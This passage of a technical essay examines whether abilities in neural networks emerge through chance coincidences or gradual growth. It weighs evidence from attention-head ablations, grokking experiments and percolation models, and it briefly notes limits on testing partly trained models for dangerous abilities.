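If each missing part has a 10% chance of being in place at each attempt, the wait for all of them is short when parts stay in place once found. But if the model keeps the parts only when all are present at once, each additional part makes the wait ten times longer.

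| Missing parts | Average attempts if found parts stay | Average attempts if all must coincide |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 15 | 100 |
| 3 | 18 | 1,000 |

Dong writes the wait for *m* missing parts as

wait ∝ e^(βm)

where β measures how much each part adds. In the example, β is about 2.3, the natural logarithm of 10.

To test this, Dong trained small transformers on parity, the odd-or-even task that Barak and colleagues used. Some models had already learned to use a few of the bits that matter. The table shows the median time to learn the full task for models missing three of these bits.

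| Bits that matter | Bits already learned | Missing bits | Median steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 4,550 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 6,225 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 5,412 |

The wait depended mainly on how many bits were missing, and hardly at all on the total. The estimates are imprecise, since any median from about 1,300 to 8,000 steps would fall within all three 95% intervals. The task is a larger limitation, because partial progress cannot improve predictions in parity. The experiment shows how learning works when partial progress doesn't help, but not whether this is true of real language.

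### Removing one part

Dong removed attention heads from real language models, the Pythia models with 70 million, 160 million and 410 million weights. The tests covered seven abilities, including copying, counting and subject-verb agreement, at five checkpoints. In 32 cases, the model had the ability and at least two heads were individually necessary for it. Removing one of those heads left a median of 17% of the ability, while removing a random other head left 100%. If each necessary head had contributed an equal share, removing one would have left between 50% and 83%.

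This is clear evidence that some abilities depend heavily on particular heads, but the argument against partial progress has three weaknesses.

Dong's method of choosing heads partly guarantees the result. It counts a head as a part only if the ability collapses when that head is removed, so heads that contribute only a share tend to be excluded before the comparison. Dong also found that removing one head at a time stops working as a test once a model has several heads for the same job. At the final checkpoints of the 410-million-weight and 1-billion-weight models, no single head was necessary for copying.

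Dong also scored most of the 32 cases by accuracy, which can make a partial loss look complete, and used a continuous score in just six. Suppose four heads each add 1 to the score of the right answer, and the rest of the network scores a wrong answer 3.5 higher than the right one. With all four heads, the right answer scores 0.5 higher than the wrong one. Without one head, it scores 0.5 lower, so accuracy falls from 100% to 0%. If these are the only two answers, its probability falls only from 62% to 38%.

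The most serious weakness is that a mechanism can fail this test even if it grew gradually. In the network with two weights multiplied together, removing either weight makes the output zero. Yet the network needed no lucky coincidence to learn, because both weights started slightly above zero and the growth of each sped up the growth of the other. Having all parts but one is useless only if the missing part is completely absent, and during training a part can be 5% present.

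*Understanding AI from the Inside* points out more generally that removing a head shows only that a particular checkpoint needs it, not that the ability arose because the head formed. Testing the second claim requires changing how the mechanism forms. The survey describes an experiment in which Olsson and colleagues altered the attention calculation so that each position automatically received information about the previous token. One-layer models then gained an ability to learn from context that they otherwise never developed, and deeper models gained it earlier, so a lack of previous-token information had evidently limited both.

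### Whether the timing looks random

How much waiting times vary between similar runs can help distinguish a chance event from gradual growth. If a run has the same small chance of success at every step, the standard deviation of the waiting times should be about as large as their mean. With gradual growth, similar runs should take similar amounts of time.

Dong found both patterns. When the task was easy, waiting times varied by only about 7% of their mean. In the hardest versions, they were distributed almost as they would be by pure chance. Dong later discovered that the models in these versions had learned a shortcut that needed only two parts instead of three. The timing results are still valid, but they don't show what happens when three parts have to coincide.

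The theory also assumes "mixing", meaning that before the jump the weights wander enough that their position no longer depends on where they started. Each stretch of training is then a fresh attempt. Nobody has proved this for transformers, as Dong acknowledges. In the parity results of Barak and colleagues, the waiting time depended heavily on the starting weights, which is evidence against mixing. Dong attributes this to batch size, since larger batches average out the noise and let a weak but steady signal guide the weights, while noise dominates in small batches. This is plausible, and it implies that the same task can be learned either by following a steady signal or by random wandering.

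Hong and Hong's five runs provide a rough check on word formation. Suppose each run had waited for one chance event with a mean wait of μ steps. After the first run changed, the probability that the other four would follow within *r* steps is

P = (1 − e^(−r/μ))⁴

If the mean wait is 240 steps, the probability that all five runs would change within 20 steps of one another is about 1 in 24,000. Hong and Hong report only that the runs changed in the same range of steps. If that range was 170 steps wide, such as from step 230 to step 400, the probability is about 7%. A single random event with a constant chance per step from the start of training is therefore an unlikely explanation, and a very unlikely one if the runs changed at nearly the same step.

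### Gradual early parts with a chance ending

A long period of gradual learning followed by a short wait for a chance event fits much better. If all five runs reached the final stage together and the chance event then took only 10 steps on average, they would all change within 20 steps of one another about 56% of the time.

Dong's full theory has this form, since parts that are useful by themselves develop early and only the last step requires a coincidence. The two accounts are therefore compatible, and the question is how much of the wait each explains.

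Dong's own measurements suggest that chance explains rather little in real language models. In the parity task, each additional part made the wait at least 11 times as long. In Pythia, β was about 0.23, so each one made it only about 1.26 times as long. Dong takes this to mean that the easy early stages leave only a small, well-guided final step, which is close to saying that partial progress counts.

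The timing of induction heads is also fairly predictable. An induction head needs an earlier head that looks at the previous token. Dong found that induction heads took about 1.24 times as many steps to form as those earlier heads, and used this ratio to predict the time for six other Pythia models, with a median error of 5%. If the extra 24% had been a purely random wait, the median error would have been about 12%, though six models are too few for this difference to be strong evidence. Dong offers the result as a counterexample to the claim by Baherwani and colleagues that timing is random. But both could be right, since the earlier head may form at different times in different runs, and its timing could still predict when the induction head will form.

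A more direct test would start several training runs from the same checkpoint, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* calls a forked-run experiment. For the Shakespeare model, one could copy the weights at step 220 and continue training 20 times, with the text in a different order each time. If "you" appeared at nearly the same step in every run, the weights at step 220 largely determined when it would appear. If the step varied widely, chance mattered after that point. The test should follow individual words, because chance events for hundreds of words could average out and make the overall timing look regular.

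### What a performance curve cannot establish

Many scientists who study complex systems use "emergence" for a reorganisation that allows a new and simpler description of the system, as Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) do in *Large Language Models and Emergence*. Engineers, for example, can predict the flow of a liquid from its pressure and density without following each molecule. The change need not be abrupt, and even a jump that came from a sudden alignment of parts would not be emergent in this sense.

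An abrupt change need not be emergent either. Krakauer and colleagues point out that a computer program may do nothing useful until someone adds the last line, and then work perfectly, without any emergence. If Dong is right about the final step, an ability that appears once its last part is in place could also be abrupt without being emergent.

Their standard is stricter for language models than for liquids. Water molecules are all alike, and nobody adjusts them one by one to produce a wave. Training adjusts every weight to reproduce patterns in human text, so a new ability may only mean that the network has learned more of those patterns. Researchers can't tell from a graph of performance whether that is all that happened, so they have to look inside the network.

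Berti and colleagues break this into three questions: whether a simple internal mechanism tracks the ability, whether changing the mechanism changes the behaviour, and whether the mechanism's state is enough to predict the behaviour without knowing the individual weights. The character-counting curve is good evidence for a yes to the first two. The Pythia experiments also provide good evidence for the second, because replacing attention patterns made the ability appear earlier. All three questions remain open for word formation in the Shakespeare model, because Hong and Hong measured only the generated text.

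A change distributed across millions of weights may still have a simple description if it involves only three or four directions. If it needs thousands of unrelated directions, there may be no description much shorter than the list of weights, even if the text improves just as suddenly.

### Testing a model before training ends

A model's internals and its behaviour can change at different times. In Gopalani and Hu's experiment, attention improved while the loss was still on its plateau, and the patched Pythia models had most of what they needed before their answers improved. With all-or-nothing scoring, a score can also jump when the mechanism has barely changed.

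This matters for safety because developers may test a partly trained model for dangerous abilities and use the results to predict what the finished model will do. *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that such tests give limited assurance if an ability can appear after a small amount of further training. A model that fails a test may lack the ability entirely or lack only the right attention patterns in a few heads, and developers can't tell which from its answers alone. A reassuring result from one training run also may not apply to another, since Pythia models of the same size gained abilities at different times.

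Tracking internal changes could give earlier warning, but a developer would have to know what to measure before the ability appeared. In most of the evidence, researchers found the early signs only after studying the finished mechanism, as Nanda and colleagues did. Dong did predict when induction heads would form, using one attention score at step 512, less than 0.4% of the way through training, with a median error of about 13%. But induction heads are unusually well understood, and researchers already knew which earlier head to watch. For a dangerous ability that no model has yet shown, developers would have no finished mechanism to study.

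## Whether the change sharpens as the system grows

A phase transition becomes sharper as the system grows, and physicists test for this by repeating the same measurement at several sizes. Hong and Hong trained only one size of model, so their curves can't show whether the change would be sharper in a larger one.

### Where the sharpness comes from

A simple example shows why size matters. Suppose a system has *d* parts that must all be in state A or all in state B. A control *u*, such as temperature, slightly favours B once it passes a critical value u_c. If each part contributes equally to the preference, the probability of B is

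P(B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d(u − u_c)))

This is the usual S-curve, whose steepness is the number of parts. The rise from 10% to 90% spans a range of 0.044 in *u* with 100 parts and 0.00044 with 10,000, even though each part responds to *u* equally gradually in both cases.

If each part switches independently, the change is a crossover. The share of parts in state B then follows an S-curve with a steepness of 1, so it rises over a range of 4.4 however many parts there are.

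The test therefore needs a size variable (here *d*), a control (*u*) and an order parameter (the share of parts in state B).

### The sequence of checks

Physicists begin by checking that the curve gets steeper with size. They then look for a shared crossing point, using the Binder cumulant:

U = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩ / (3⟨m²⟩²)

Here *m* is the order parameter and the angle brackets denote averages over repeated measurements. In a magnet above its critical temperature, the values of *m* form a bell curve around zero, and U is close to 0. Well below that temperature, *m* is close to either +m₀ or −m₀, and U is close to 2/3. U gets closer to these two limits in larger magnets, so the curves of U against temperature for different sizes cross near the critical temperature.

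The next check is how much *m* fluctuates, usually measured as the system's size *d* times the variance of *m*. If the parts switch independently, the variance of their average is at most 1/(4d), so the product never exceeds 1/4. If they all switch together, the product can reach d/4. A peak in the product that keeps growing with size is evidence of a transition, while one that levels off is evidence of a crossover.

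Physicists first check that the change sharpens as the system grows, and only then ask whether the transition is first-order or continuous. In a first-order transition, two states are equally favoured at the critical point, so repeated measurements form two clusters, whereas in a continuous transition the measurements form one broad cluster.

### Grokking with larger primes

*Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied these checks to small transformers that learned addition modulo a prime *p*. The researchers used *p* as the size variable and kept the network the same, so a larger *p* meant a larger task. The control variable was the fraction of all p² sums included in the training set. They ran 50 seeds for each combination of 13 primes from 53 to 251 and 10 training fractions, for a total of 6,500 runs.

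Their order parameter describes the inside of the network. They recorded its hidden states on sums outside the training set and measured how much the states varied in each direction. Then they computed

m = log (variance in the top five directions / variance in all the others)

This number rises when the hidden states become concentrated in a few directions, as they do when the network learns the general rule. Bi and colleagues averaged it over the last 40 recorded checkpoints, so it describes the network at the end of training but doesn't show how the network changed before then.

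The curves became steeper with *p*. A second set of runs used six primes up to 397 and 11 fractions between 0.36 and 0.46.

| Result | 13 primes, 53 to 251 | 6 primes, 149 to 397 |
|---|---|---|
| Fraction at which the Binder curves cross | 0.390 | 0.418 |
| Spread of the crossings | 0.057 | 0.019 |
| AIC difference in favour of a growing peak | 11.4 | 16.8 |
| Lowest U, extrapolated to infinite *p* | 0.00 ± 0.16 | −0.67 ± 0.11 |

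AIC, the Akaike information criterion, compares how well two formulas fit the same data. In one formula the fluctuation peak grows as a power of *p*, and in the other it levels off, as in a smooth crossover. Both have two adjustable numbers, so the difference in AIC depends only on their errors and the number of data points. If each prime supplied one point, the squared error of the levelling formula was about 2.4 times that of the power law in the first set and 16 times in the second. The second figure comes from only six points.

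The order of the transition remains unresolved. A negative U suggests a mixture of two states. For example, if *m* were 1 in 10 of 50 runs and 0 in the other 40, U would be −0.67. But the runs formed a single cluster at every setting Bi and colleagues checked near the crossing.

### How far the evidence goes

The levelling formula, A(1 − e^(−bp)), was easy to beat because it can at most double when *p* doubles. A peak that grew faster than that over the tested range would favour the power law, even if it levelled off at larger primes. Bi and colleagues call the formula a simple alternative and acknowledge that they did not test every kind of crossover. Their primes also cover less than a tenfold range, and their estimates of one scaling exponent varied from 0.5 to 3.0.

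Bi and colleagues also calculated fluctuations differently from physicists. They multiplied the variance across seeds by the number of seeds, always 50, instead of by the size of the system. The growth in the peak must therefore come from the variance of *m* itself. Unlike a score between 0 and 1, whose variance is at most a quarter, this *m* has no upper limit, so its variance could grow simply because *m* takes larger values at larger primes.

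Finally, the larger tasks got less training relative to their size. Each run lasted at most 40,000 updates, with 512 sums per update. At a training fraction of 0.4, that allows about 18,000 passes through the training set when *p* is 53, but only about 325 when *p* is 397. Longer training might move the crossing. Bi and colleagues also note that the network's fixed width could become the bottleneck at much larger primes.

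The study is good evidence that the result of training depends more sharply on the amount of data as the task grows, but weaker evidence that this sharpening would continue without limit.

### A first-order transition in theory

The theory of grokking by Rubin and colleagues does reach that limit. In one of their examples, a network learns a cubic function from noisy training. They enlarged the network, the inputs and the data set together while holding this quantity fixed:

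u = n²σₐ² / (σ⁴dN)

Here *n* is the number of examples, *d* the number of inputs, *N* the number of neurons, σ² the noise and σₐ² the scale of the output weights. In the limit, a first-order transition occurs when *u* reaches a critical value, which was about 30 in their example. In experiments with 200 networks, scaling up the system made the change sharper, as the theory predicts.

Even a first-order transition can happen without a jump in the output. In one such theory of modular addition, there is a mixed stage when only some neurons have learned the task. It lasts while the noise falls from about 0.227 to 0.175, and the error shrinks by about 30% over that range. The calculation also uses an approximation that removes the gap between training and test performance, which is the defining feature of grokking.

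### Why training time is a different kind of control

In both studies, researchers chose a setting, trained the network for a long time and then measured the result, just as physicists hold a temperature steady and let a material settle. Pan, Aggarwal and Pixley (2026) explicitly distinguish the control setting from time in *Pruning-induced phases in fully-connected neural networks*. They treat the number of training images as the system's size, the share of neurons switched off as the control, and training epochs as time. They interpret their results as what happens after a very long time.

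Word formation is plotted against training time, which Hong and Hong treat as the counterpart of temperature. Unlike temperature, training time can't be held fixed while the system settles, because a model at update 240 either moves on to update 241 or stops training with its weights frozen where they are. In their literature review, Hong and Hong mention a warning by Bahri and colleagues that training takes place far from equilibrium, which makes "phase transition" a metaphor.

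The number of updates a rise takes depends on how fast training goes. Halving the learning rate might spread the same rise over twice as many updates, just as water takes longer to boil on a low burner but still boils at the same temperature.

Measuring the width relative to the whole wait can also make the rise look sharper than it is. In the two-weight network, smaller starting weights delay the rise without shortening it. If the midpoint moves from update 460 to update 690, the rise shrinks from 48% of the wait to 32%, although it takes the same number of updates. *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* uses relative time because grokking times differed by orders of magnitude between sizes. This is a sensible way to line up the runs, but a narrower curve on that axis may only reflect a longer wait.

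Differences in timing between runs also distort the fluctuation check. If one run is generally 20 updates behind another, it learns all its words later. The fluctuations then grow with the number of words, even if learning one word has no effect on learning another.

The change over training time could still become sharper as the system grows. In the parity network that Barak and colleagues analysed, the plateau's share of training time approached 100% as the task grew. But a test based on training time needs its own null model, because the change can also look sharper when the rise takes the same time and only the plateau before it gets longer.

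### Scaling over training time

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks*, did use training time as the control. They trained two-layer networks on modular addition and recorded the epoch at which each run first reached 50% test accuracy. Over seven values of the modulus *p* and 350 runs, the spread in this epoch, relative to its mean, shrank as

relative spread ∝ p^(−1/ν), with ν ≈ 1.40

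Doubling *p* therefore cut the spread by about 39%. The average accuracy curves for the seven moduli also nearly overlapped once Chen and colleagues rescaled the time axis by a power of *p*.

This is the closest existing parallel to the test that word formation needs. However, the runs may only have generalised at more similar times, which would make the average curve steeper even if no single run changed faster. Each run had its own random split of the data, and differences between splits matter less when there are more examples.

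Chen and colleagues estimated ν a second way, using renormalization, which examines how a system's interactions change as its details are repeatedly blurred. They arranged 500 neurons in a line so that strongly interacting ones tended to be close together, then merged neighbours in pairs. Near a critical point, each round of merging should multiply small deviations by a fixed factor. They found a factor of about 1.62 for deviations linked to training time, which gives ν = 1/log₂(1.62), or about 1.44. This and four other exponents agreed with direct measurements to within 10%.

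The agreement is striking, but the calculation is fragile because a handful of points largely determined the result. The fit used 65 combinations of epoch and weight decay, but it gave the central combination a weight of 1, its nearest neighbours in epoch 0.21 and its nearest neighbours in weight decay 0.05. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that their trained networks are not samples from an equilibrium.

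Wang (2026), in *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, measured size by the number of weights instead. The networks learned XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Wang measured cascades, in which a disturbance in the gradients spreads from weight to weight. Doubling the number of weights made the largest cascade about 1.9 times as large before the networks learned the task and 2.3 times as large afterwards. This factor changed continuously during training, and XOR has only four examples, which were used for both training and testing. The result shows that the relationship between network size and the largest cascade changes during learning, but it does not show that larger networks learn more abruptly.

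### Percolation in a formal language

In *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2025) studied a task closer to language. They trained a transformer on artificial sentences involving 900 entities and 18,000 properties, such as "man" and "tall". The entities and properties belonged to ten classes, and the model had to learn which properties each entity could have. It learned grammar within about 100 updates. Much later, it began to accept valid pairs that it had never seen, apparently by inferring the classes.

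Their explanation uses percolation, the theory of when scattered links join into one large network. Let *E* be the number of entities and *K* the number of properties, and suppose the model has seen each possible pair with probability *q*. An entity then leads to about *qK* properties, and each of those leads to about *qE* entities. The connected group keeps growing if q²EK is greater than 1, so the threshold is

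q_c = 1/√(EK)

At that point the model has seen about √(EK) pairs, or roughly 4,000 in this language. Quadrupling the number of properties should therefore make the change happen twice as late, and it did in the experiments. The ability to unscramble sentences about these properties followed a different rule, in which quadrupling the number of properties made the ability appear eight times as late. Lubana and colleagues don't explain why.

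Their result shows that the structure of a language can predict when an ability appears, which most accounts of emergence don't predict. It is weaker evidence about sharpness, because they did not test whether the rise narrowed with size and averaged over only three seeds. After the threshold, the score for matching entities with properties rose gradually to about 30–35%. That fits percolation, in which the largest group grows continuously from nothing.

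Training time is a more natural control here because every update used newly generated sentences, so training time also measured how much of the language the model had seen. In the Shakespeare experiment, the training text was 1 million characters long. The model had processed about 2 million characters by update 240, if the batches were the same size as in Tao Hong's earlier run. Further training mostly repeated text it had already seen.

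### The choice of size can change the answer

The Random Language Model generates text from grammar rules with random weights, without training. The text is babble when ε, a temperature-like setting, is high, and structured when ε is low. Earlier work by DeGiuli suggested that the change from babble to structure was a phase transition.

*Absence of Phase Transition in Random Language Model* (Nakaishi and Hukushima, 2021) concluded that the change was only a gradual crossover for any fixed number *N* of hidden symbols (grammatical categories such as "noun phrase"), even for infinitely large sentence structures. But *Phase structure of the Random Language Model* (Giorlandino, De Giuli and Goldt, 2026) let *N* grow while lowering ε so that x = ε log N stayed fixed, and found a series of transitions, including a steep drop in the unpredictability of the text at x = 1/8.

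The two results are compatible. With 10 symbols, x = 1/8 corresponds to an ε of about 0.054. With a million symbols, it corresponds to about 0.009. The transition moves towards ε = 0 as the grammar grows, so making the text longer never makes it appear.

Other grammars can have transitions without this double limit. *Berezinskii–Kosterlitz–Thouless transition in a context-sensitive random language model* (2024) reports one in a grammar whose rules depend on surrounding symbols. *Phase transition on a context-sensitive random language model with short range interactions* (Toji, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) found that a transition remained when the rules used only a fixed length of context.

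In Hong and Hong's experiment, generating 300,000 characters instead of 30,000 would therefore reduce the noise but would not make the system larger in any relevant sense.

### A test for words

Hong and Hong name "lexical-level coherence" as their order parameter, but they measure it with several statistics of the generated text, including dispersion. A single number would be better, such as the probability that the model completes a word correctly from its first letter, including the closing space, averaged over the vocabulary. This probability is continuous, lies between 0 and 1 and does not depend on the decoding method. Bi and colleagues would object that it describes performance, so researchers should also track an internal quantity, such as the attention to earlier letters in the word.

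Word length is the most obvious measure of system size, but it can produce false sharpening because a product of per-character probabilities (*q* in the table) rises more steeply for longer words.

| Predictions needed | *q* when the word reaches 50% | Range of *q* from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.92 | 0.24 |
| 20 | 0.97 | 0.10 |

The crossing check exposes this effect, because the curves for different lengths never meet between 0 and 1 and their midpoints drift towards 1.

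If the loss per character halves whenever training time doubles, a word of any length takes about 22 times as many updates to reach 90% accuracy as to reach 10%. If the transition sharpened with word length, this ratio would shrink towards 1 as words got longer.

Vocabulary size is probably the best size variable, because increasing it enlarges the task without changing the model, as increasing *p* does in modular addition. Researchers could invent vocabularies of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 five-letter words, built from shared syllables so that learning one word could help with another. They could then vary how often each word occurs in the training text, and train every model until it stops improving. The amount of data would then be the control parameter, and no run would fail to learn words merely because it was stopped too early.

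The fluctuation check would then help show whether the model learns words independently. If it does, the number of words times the variance across runs of their average completion probability can't exceed 1/4. With 1,000 words, the standard deviation of that average would be at most about 1.6 percentage points. If the words depend on one another strongly enough to appear together, the standard deviation could be many times larger, and the product would grow with the number of words.

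Model width is harder to use. Bi and colleagues argue that changing it switches between different kinds of system instead of enlarging one. Width can also change the speed of learning, so researchers would have to adjust the learning rate and starting weights to keep the models comparable.

| Size variable | What to keep the same | Result that would count against a transition |
|---|---|---|
| Word length | Word frequency, alphabet, model | The 90% and 10% times keep the same ratio, or the curves have no shared crossing |
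| Vocabulary | Word length, syllables, model | The rise stops narrowing, the crossing keeps drifting, or the fluctuation peak levels off |
| Model width | Text, depth, comparable learning speed | The rise settles at a fixed number of updates |

The range of sizes should be much wider than in the grokking study, and the model's capacity should not prevent this. Five random letters contain about 23.5 bits, so a model with 3.6 million weights, storing two bits per weight, could hold about 300,000 such words, 30 times the largest vocabulary proposed here.
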